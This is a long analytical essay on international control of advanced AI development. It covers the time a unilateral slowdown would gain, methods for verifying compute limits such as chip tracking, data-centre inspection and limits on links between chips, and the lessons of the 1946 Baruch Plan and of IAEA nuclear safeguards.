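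The host government would remain the main restraint on the company. It could block a product or halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, though it would promise not to nationalise the company. If the company or its host broke its commitments, other governments could vote their shares, refuse the company access to their markets or sue in American courts. As a last resort, they could seize data centres in their own territory. Bostrom also suggested that several parties might jointly hold the power to switch off critical hardware remotely.

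These measures would help foreign investors if the host cheated them, but they would do little about a country that sold its shares and started its own project. The plan also spreads the gains from AGI without giving shareholders much reason to wait for it. They usually want the company to grow quickly, so any slowing would have to come from the host's laws.

### If one rival refuses

Advocates of a global authority reply that these measures all depend on the goodwill of whichever company or country is fastest, since one company can undo an agreement among companies and one country can undo another's ban. A simple model shows how much time the others can gain if the fastest does not cooperate.

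Suppose two countries are progressing at the same speed, and the one that is *L* months ahead slows to a fraction *s* of that speed. Its lead shrinks by 1 − *s* months of progress every month, so the rival catches up after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at about six months, which gives these results.

| Speed of the leading country | When the rival draws level | Progress postponed by then |
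|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| Nine-tenths of full speed | 5 years | 6 months |

The leader can use up its lead quickly or slowly, but either way the time it gains equals the length of that lead. In the model, the rival progresses independently of the leader. If Chinese companies instead rely heavily on copying American AI models, slowing the leader would slow them too, and the leader would gain more time.

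Six months could be valuable if researchers were close to solving a particular safety problem, and a country could gain that time through its own rules, without anyone else's consent. The year or two Amodei hopes for would require Chinese cooperation or a longer lead over China, and a halt of decades would require every capable country to take part. But a global authority would face the same refusals. If China stayed outside a treaty agency, the members would gain no more time than the United States could gain alone, unless they could force China to slow down or put enough pressure on it to change its mind.

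## Whether limits on AI could be verified

A deal between rivals will last only if each can tell whether the other is keeping it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two governments do not need to trust each other, but that holding back is rational for either only if it is confident the other is constrained too. Advocates of a treaty agency think inspectors could provide that confidence, because training a leading model takes scarce and expensive chips. Sceptics answer that smugglers already get such chips past export controls, and that anyone breaking the treaty would need fewer of them every year.

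In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI dated November 2024 and reissued in June 2025, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed possible verification methods. They assumed that a government would be willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they wanted verification to make a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long. They concluded that governments with enough political will could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, although the vast majority of the methods needed years of research first. Both conclusions can hold because access for inspectors can replace some of the missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre and count the chips do not need chips that report on themselves.

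| Step | What inspectors would examine | How ready the methods are |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Factory output, shipments, signals from the chips | A register could start within a year; secure signals would take at least two |
| Find chips already sold | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use | They work for large sites |
| Inspect data centres | The chips themselves, in person and by camera | Ready |
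| Tell training from the use of finished models | Network traffic, power use, repeated calculations | Pilot projects |
| Detect banned research | People, code and records | Interviews and rewards for informants are ready; most automated checks are not |

### Counting new chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Besides TSMC and ASML, the industry depends on three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors at these plants could register each chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how employees used to watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate. Doing this for millions of chips is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Our latest work* that Broadcom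 alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026.

Counting AI chips at the factory is useful only if the manufacturer knows who is really buying them. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company, after a chip made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei processor. American rules bar Huawei from buying such chips. China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

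Chips are harder to follow once they are sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced routes that were still open, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. This is a hard test of tracking, because China has no reason to help enforce American export controls. Under a treaty, China would have promised to help, though it might break that promise.

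A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server sends it a signal and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Dorsey noted in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Its main weakness is that each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought that the most capable governments could probably extract the keys from existing chips.

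Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who with two colleagues had compared five ways to check the location of chips. They judged that only timed signals and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

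The chip industry's trade association is less positive. In March 2026 it called the tracking rules in a proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, "potentially infeasible". But one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), though he has nothing in writing. Tech Policy Press objected that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A customer in another country may be using a processor in Singapore, and better technology would not remove this problem.

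### Finding the chips already sold

A treaty would start with a large stock of untracked chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of verification proposals draws on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expected further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

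Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw a large, steady load.

The table below combines these findings with two proposed limits, MIRI's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and ControlAI's 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Its figures are based on the same assumption as before, that the chips run at half their full speed.

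| Hidden H100s | What shows from outside | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling plant unusual for the size of the building | 2.3 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 7.6 months | 630 years |

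A site too small for satellites to pick out could exceed MIRI's limit in about three weeks, but would need decades to exceed ControlAI's. ControlAI's limit is much easier to police, but it allows far more capable models. These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and a site at the top of that range could exceed even ControlAI's limit within a year.

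### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site, install cameras and return to check. They can examine a random sample rather than every chip. If the owner of 10,000 chips has secretly removed 100, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If the owner has removed only 16, the chance falls to about 38 per cent.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review, rates physical inspection as ready to use and as the method with the strongest precedent, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. The most demanding version, which would include destroying sample chips to look for tampering, is not yet feasible. Visits also have to come at short notice. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Rehman points out that the American bill mentions only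 "periodic" audits, and that an owner who knew the date could clear the site beforehand.

### Telling training from use

Developers use the same kinds of chip to train AI models and to run them. Verifying a treaty that bans large training runs but lets people keep using existing models therefore requires knowing what the chips are being used for.

One method is for the chips' owner to log every job and for inspectors to rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If the logged jobs are genuine and fill nearly all the chips' running time, too little is left for a banned run. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take one H100 chip at half speed about 556,000 hours. A site with 10,000 of them has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of those hours, or more than 99 per cent at a site ten times larger. Rerunning the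 jobs would also require a facility that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order".

Another method is to limit the connections between chips. A model in use sends out text, at a few bytes a word, but groups of chips training a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A large model can have trillions of weights. Inspectors could therefore hinder training while still allowing ordinary use by letting chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128 and only slowly with any others. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. The method works less well against reinforcement learning, because much of the computing consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use from outside.

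Engineers have begun to test such methods. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot that records a rack's network traffic and recomputes some of its work. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a mid-2026 post by developers who want more support for the field. The post includes no results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed a device that would record all traffic at a cluster's connection to the outside world, but the device is so far a schematic design.

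All this is far from a working system. The statement that AI company employees signed in July 2026 said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026). The following month, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the engineers working on the problem as a small group.

### Catching banned research

A new training method can be a few lines of code, which its inventor can memorize and take abroad. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), a paper from MIRI, cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep sixteen H100s without monitoring.

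Research becomes more visible as it grows. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret laboratory would eventually want to test its best ideas on thousands of chips. If those chips were in a declared data centre, reviewers could search the training code for unfamiliar methods.

Scher lists 28 measures, some of which prevent banned research rather than detect it. The best established rely on information from people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI, and some of those asked to break a ban might report it. The US financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agency could copy that scheme and add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher guesses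 that making the research a crime would cut the total effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

Inside known AI companies, software could scan code and experiment logs and alert a person only when it detected something suspicious. Inspectors would have to make sure that the software scanned all the code and logs and that nobody had disguised anything to avoid detection.

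These measures would be much weaker if AI did the research. A secret project would then need few people, leaving few potential informants, and could run on unmonitored chips. Scher concluded that secret data centres were the hardest problem for a research ban, especially if AI could already do the research when the ban began.

### Chips compared with uranium and plutonium

Many of these proposals borrow from the inspection of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb.

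| | Fissile material | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few states can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Fewer than 20 factories make the best chips, but millions are already in civilian use |
| Visibility | It is radioactive, and processing it leaves traces | A chip looks like other electronics; only large sites stand out |
| Is it used up? | A bomb consumes its material | A chip can train one model after another |
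| Can anyone copy it? | No | Nobody can easily copy a chip, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| Number of sites | More than 1,000 under IAEA safeguards | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 |

The supply of chips is easier to control than that of uranium, because no uranium mine matters as much to nuclear weapons as TSMC and ASML do to AI. Chips also go out of date within years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer, so an agency that controlled new production would worry less over time about chips it had lost track of. The number of large sites is within the range that nuclear inspectors already handle, though they would have many more to inspect if the treaty also covered small sites.

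The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest on copying. A careful count can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because the original stays in place. The copy may also run without a data centre. According to Epoch AI, the best freely available models that run on a single consumer graphics card have lagged the most advanced models by a year or less. Chip controls could therefore delay the training of a dangerous model but would do much less to contain one that already existed.

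### How long a compute limit would last

Roodman and Bye's September 2026 report for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the price of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. It found that the price falls fastest just after a new level of performance appears, at about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to about fivefold two years later. One possible reason is that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

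This estimate concerns the cost of running models. It shows that each year a hidden site could get far more AI labour, including research, for the same money, but it does not directly show how quickly a limit on training would become outdated. Separate estimates suggest that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training becomes *r* times more efficient each year, the number of chips a run needs falls from *N* to *n* in log(*N*/*n*) / log(*r*) years. For a run that takes 100,000 chips today, this gives the following times.

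| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 10,000 chips are enough, about the smallest site that satellites reliably find | Until 100 chips are enough, which fit in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 13-fold, if training improved as fast as the cost of use | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

These times don't account for faster chips, which would shorten them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued on similar grounds that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, and that people will find a way around any single point of control. The figures support that view for a halt lasting decades, and at the faster rates for a much shorter one. A run that takes 100,000 chips today would stay large enough for satellites to find for about two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and for less than a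 year at the other two rates. A longer halt would also have to slow the improvement in methods, so its success would depend on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

### Inspecting without revealing secrets

The access inspectors need for a reliable check could also help their government steal technology or data. A frontier developer's data centre holds its training methods, its customers' data and model weights that are very expensive to produce. Some data centres may also run military or intelligence work. Inspectors allowed into military sites might learn how a rival plans to fight, but exempting those sites would let a government move its banned training there.

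Engineers hope to reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy by letting inspectors check a narrow claim and nothing else. For example, a developer might prove that its chips were only running finished models, without revealing the models' weights or users' prompts. Limits on the connections between chips already come close to this, since inspectors can check the cables without seeing the code. More precise checks need a device that neither side could tamper with or use for spying. Governments may find such devices hard to accept. In July 2025, while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer concerns that chips it sold in China might have tracking features or hidden controls.

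American and Chinese researchers are at least working on verification together. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined what past cooperation suggests about how far the two countries could check each other's AI.

### What would settle the argument

The best evidence would come from a test in which skilled inspectors tried to catch skilled cheats. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. In an AI version, the United States and China would each hide computing clusters of several sizes on their own territory and disguise some training as ordinary use at a declared site. The other country's inspectors would have a fixed time to find both. If they found nearly every cluster large enough to break the proposed limit within a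 few months, and did so without learning valuable secrets, sceptics could no longer reasonably say that verification was impossible.

Advocates of a compute limit should change their minds if the inspectors failed, or if a small team used a hundred ordinary chips to train a model as capable as the best available. In the second case, the limit would no longer stop the models it was meant to stop, even if inspectors could account for every large data centre in the world.

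## The failed attempt of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control

The closest precedent for a global authority over AGI is a plan that the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. An international body would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The Americans who first drafted the plan began by asking whether inspectors could catch cheats, as writers on AI do now, and decided that inspectors alone could not.

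On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to create an Atomic Energy Commission, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, praised the vote as the UN's first important act for peace, according to the newspaper report *U.N.O. AND ATOMIC ENERGY* (Papers Past). The Commission had twelve members, the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. Its mandate, set out in the General Assembly's *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons and how to protect states that complied from those that cheated.

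### Why inspectors would not be enough

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to prepare an American position. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the science. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

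The consultants first considered a treaty that would let countries mine uranium and run reactors, subject to inspection, if they promised not to build bombs. Their first difficulty was that peaceful and military work follow almost the same route. A power reactor can also make plutonium, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owner meant to do with the product. Guarding one plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked.

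Inspectors would also fall behind the technology. They could not search well for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and a country that cheated would hide its newest methods. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for other people's bad faith.

Inspection would also leave the security dilemma in place, because a government that merely suspected its neighbour of building a bomb would have a reason to start building its own. Better instruments might solve the other problems, but this one would remain as long as each country owned plants that it could turn to making weapons.

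### An authority that owned the dangerous steps

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, refine the ore, enrich uranium and run the reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive materials for medicine or running small research reactors. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants.

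Ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine an inspector finds is a violation, whatever its purpose. MIRI's draft treaty applies the same logic to undeclared groups of AI chips. Running the plants would also keep the Authority's staff at the front of the field and give good scientists a reason to join. Advocates of a joint AGI project similarly want a monopoly that does both the research and the policing.

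The Authority could not have defended a plant against its host country, so the consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs.

Two of the plan's technical assumptions did not hold. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it could still produce power but could not be used in bombs without major further work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Department of State, 1946) records that within weeks the idea had raised enough questions that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, called a meeting of scientists to assess it. Denaturing never became the safeguard the consultants wanted. They also expected rich uranium deposits to be rare. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article from the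 Los Alamos laboratory, reports that by the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant, which made control of the mines unworkable.

The consultants had partly allowed for such surprises. They wanted arrangements that would last a decade or two and an Authority that would keep revising which work counted as safe or dangerous. But if uranium was plentiful, the Authority would have had to look for illegal mines in many more places, just as an AI agency would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

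### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he rewrote the plan before presenting it to the Commission on 14 June.

In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties that governments would fix in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could block a punishment: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

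Baruch also said that once a system of control was working and punishments were in place, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. The consultants had written only that American production must end at some stage.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June by proposing a treaty that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and only then consider measures to ensure compliance, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history.

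| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| What happens to a violator | Other countries get an early warning and decide how to respond | Punishment fixed in advance, with no veto | Punishment under national law; the Security Council veto remains |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, with no date | After controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

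Critics at home thought Baruch should not have fought over the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the real sanction would be the threat of war, which the others could make however the Council voted. They were right about a violation by the Soviet Union itself, but the voting rule could have mattered more if a smaller country had cheated and a great power had wanted to protect it. MIRI's two draft treaties on AI also differ on whether to allow a veto.

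### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

Six governments, including Britain, China and Canada, announced their support for Baruch's proposals on the day Gromyko replied, according to the American telegram *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*. Gromyko later rejected the proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. Neither side changed its position in the next six months.

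Baruch then pressed for a vote. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report that included the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko objected that removing the veto violated the UN Charter, according to the New York Herald Tribune's account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote took place in the Commission, not in the Security Council as some histories say. The report still had to go to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the vote isolated the Soviet Union but did not bind it.

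The plan had failed by early 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Gromyko presented a second Soviet plan that June, which Time called "cut from old cloth". In 1948 the United States proposed suspending the talks, with the support of most of the Commission. Soviet Ukraine's delegate told the UN Security Council in June that suspension would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on banning the bomb. The Commission stopped meeting in July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and the Assembly formally dissolved it in January 1952.

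The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. These figures come from *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest study that writers concerned with AI have made of the 1946 attempt.

### Why it failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He was fully committed to building one after August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says papers from his archive show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But Gromyko added that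 Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either, so even this account does not attribute the failure to Moscow alone.

Others blame the American terms. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The plan asked it to show both at once, and the United States would then decide whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then walked away. They attribute the problem to Baruch, but the consultants' gentler plan would have met much the same objection, because it also made control of raw materials the first step and let the United States keep its bombs in the meantime. The Soviet plan had the opposite fault, since the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone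 could check that the Soviet Union was not making some.

Secrecy and mistrust made both governments less willing to take that risk. In February 1946 newspapers revealed that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, and American support for sharing control fell. Secrecy also distorted what the Americans thought was at stake. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But Groves, who decided who could see the evidence, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. If he was right, failure at the UN would do the United States little harm for a generation.

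Finally, the two governments may have been negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that they were by the middle of 1946, and Summerscales recounts that Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". This explains the six months of deadlock well, but not why leaders on both sides had already given up.

Stalin's determination is documented well enough to explain the failure by itself. But because of the American terms, nobody found out whether a better offer would have changed his mind. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed where the Soviet plants were, at a time when some American generals and columnists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. They think success would have needed something like Stalin's early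 death, rough equality between the two powers or a far greater fear of an arms race.

### Testing the lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe draw ten lessons from the years around 1946, and some have better support than others.

1. *Radical proposals can become official policy.* This is clearly true. American policy went from a consultants' draft to a UN monopoly on dangerous atomic work in three months. But announcing the policy was cheap, since it bound nobody until other countries agreed.
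2. *Supporters have different motives and change their minds.* Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise in return for atomic information, then dropped the demand within months. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was urging the United States to withdraw from the talks.
3. *The support of hard-headed realists is possible and may be crucial.* Baruch shows that it is possible. His appointment reassured Congress, but he also made the plan harder for Moscow to accept. A failed negotiation cannot show whose support a successful one would need.
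4. *Secrecy will play a central part.* The record supports this strongly. In January 1946 American war planners assumed that they would need 196 bombs, while even at the end of that year the country had about seven.
5. *Public opinion will have a powerful effect.* It did in Washington, where it first pushed Truman towards international control and then, after the spy scandal, towards more secrecy. In Moscow Stalin decided almost alone, so the lesson holds for only one of the two governments that mattered.
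6. *Technical experts can shape policy.* They largely wrote the first plan, but they had no answer when Truman handed it to Baruch. Their hopes for denaturing also show that experts can be wrong about their own subject.
7. *Governments muddle through.* The quarrel over the veto is a good example. By Zaidi and Dafoe's own account, though, clearer thinking would probably not have saved the plan.
8. *A workable scheme is hard to agree on.* The failure is consistent with this, but it would also fit the narrower view that Truman and Stalin were an unusually bad pair to attempt it. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they are studying a single case.
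9. *Cooperation carries risks.* Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might bring a capable rival's bomb forward by as much as a year. Refusing to cooperate had a cost as well, and the American monopoly ended in 1949 anyway.
10. *Even a preventive attack may win support.* Generals and newspaper columnists did call for one, but the government never ordered it. The public was tired of war, and the air force had few bombs and did not know where many of the targets were.

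The fourth and ninth lessons are the most useful for AI because the mechanisms behind them could recur. A government that hides what it knows will misjudge its rival, and inspections that build trust also expose weaknesses.

### What is different about AI

In 1946 the American government owned its atomic plants and could have handed them over. Private companies own most of the laboratories and data centres that might produce AGI, so a joint project would have to buy them, seize them or persuade their owners. An international monopoly would therefore be harder to create than it was for uranium, which then had few commercial uses. Private ownership is less of an obstacle to a cap on training, which would not require any change of owner. Private development also helps control in one way, because companies sell their models and publish some of their methods. As a result, the United States and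 China know far more about each other's AI than the Americans knew about the Soviet bomb, and an error as large as Groves's is less likely.

The balance between the leading powers is more favourable to an agreement now than it was in 1946. Those talks stalled over who should go first, because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. If China is only months behind the United States in AI, both could stop on the same day without either giving up a monopoly. Near-equality also makes cheating more tempting, since a secret project would need to gain only a few months to take the lead. It still helps on the whole, because it allows terms that treat both sides alike.

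By 1946 everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, but AI has caused no comparable disaster, and the worst predictions about it still depend on argument. This makes it harder to win support for burdensome limits. But Hiroshima also proved that the bomb worked, and the Soviet Union sped up its own programme afterwards. An AI disaster could have a similar effect if it showed how useful the technology was as a weapon. If it showed instead that developers could not control their own systems, other governments would have less reason to copy them.

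Other countries would also have much less warning with AI. The 1946 plan could tolerate the seizure of a plant because whoever seized it would still need about a year to make a bomb, which left others time to respond. A government that seized a very large data centre could pass MIRI's training limit within hours, and could start using any finished model held there at once. If a joint AGI project spread its data centres among its members, each member would have one to seize in return, but very little time to do so.

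## What nuclear treaties and inspectors have achieved

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for a more limited arrangement. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share civil nuclear technology under an international agency. The agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. It mostly inspects mines and power stations run by others and operates none itself. The consultants of 1946 had thought that inspection alone would not be enough.

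Eisenhower offered nuclear technology as a reward for accepting limits. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, the introduction to a series that Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University co-wrote, calls this a "grand bargain" and says it helped create the IAEA but also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. India, for example, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

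### An unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. In return, these members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, made by all parties in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. Article VI sets no deadline or numerical target, and no penalty for breaking the promise.

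About 190 states have accepted these terms. Many did not want a bomb as long as their neighbours did not build one, and inspections gave them some assurance that their neighbours were not doing so. The treaty therefore eased the security dilemma for most countries, even though it left the strongest ones with nuclear weapons.

### Counting plutonium

A member without nuclear weapons first declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Each plant keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements.

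Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg should have 530 kg. If inspectors measure 526 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.

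Accounting works less well at large plants, because a small percentage error in measurement can amount to a lot of material. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could disappear without inspectors being able to prove it from the accounts. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and wipe surfaces for particles that show what a plant has been making. About once a month, they check material that a country could quickly put into a bomb. They check ordinary reactor fuel far less often.

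The accounts cover only what a government declares. Iraq belonged to the treaty and passed regular inspections throughout the 1980s while it worked on enriching uranium in secret, partly at the site the inspectors visited. They discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The consultants of 1946 had feared that inspectors would not recognise a plant that worked on a new principle, but one of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient.

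The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that some 140 states now apply. These states must also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples.

If inspectors find something wrong, they report it to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can declare a country in breach by majority vote, with no veto, and report the country to the UN Security Council. It has found six countries in breach: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The agency cannot punish anyone, as Wasil (2024) pointed out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, so enforcement depends on the Council and on individual governments, especially the great powers.

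Nuclear inspection is cheap. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, and it spends more than a third of that budget on safeguards. An AI agency would probably cost governments little compared with what they would lose by slowing AI development.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. The five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers still have their weapons. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea tested its first bomb after leaving it.

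| Country | What the IAEA did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Missed a secret programme in the 1980s | Military defeat exposed the programme, and inspectors then dismantled it |
| South Africa | Checked in the early 1990s that the country had dismantled its six bombs | It has stayed in the treaty without nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Found in 1992 that the country had understated its plutonium production | It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |

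Inspectors failed to detect cheating in Iraq. In North Korea they detected it within months of their first visit, but nobody was willing to use enough force or offer enough reward to stop the programme for good. In South Africa they could confirm that the government had given up its bombs, but they had not caused that decision. The government made it as the Cold War and its war in Angola ended and as it prepared to hand over power at home.

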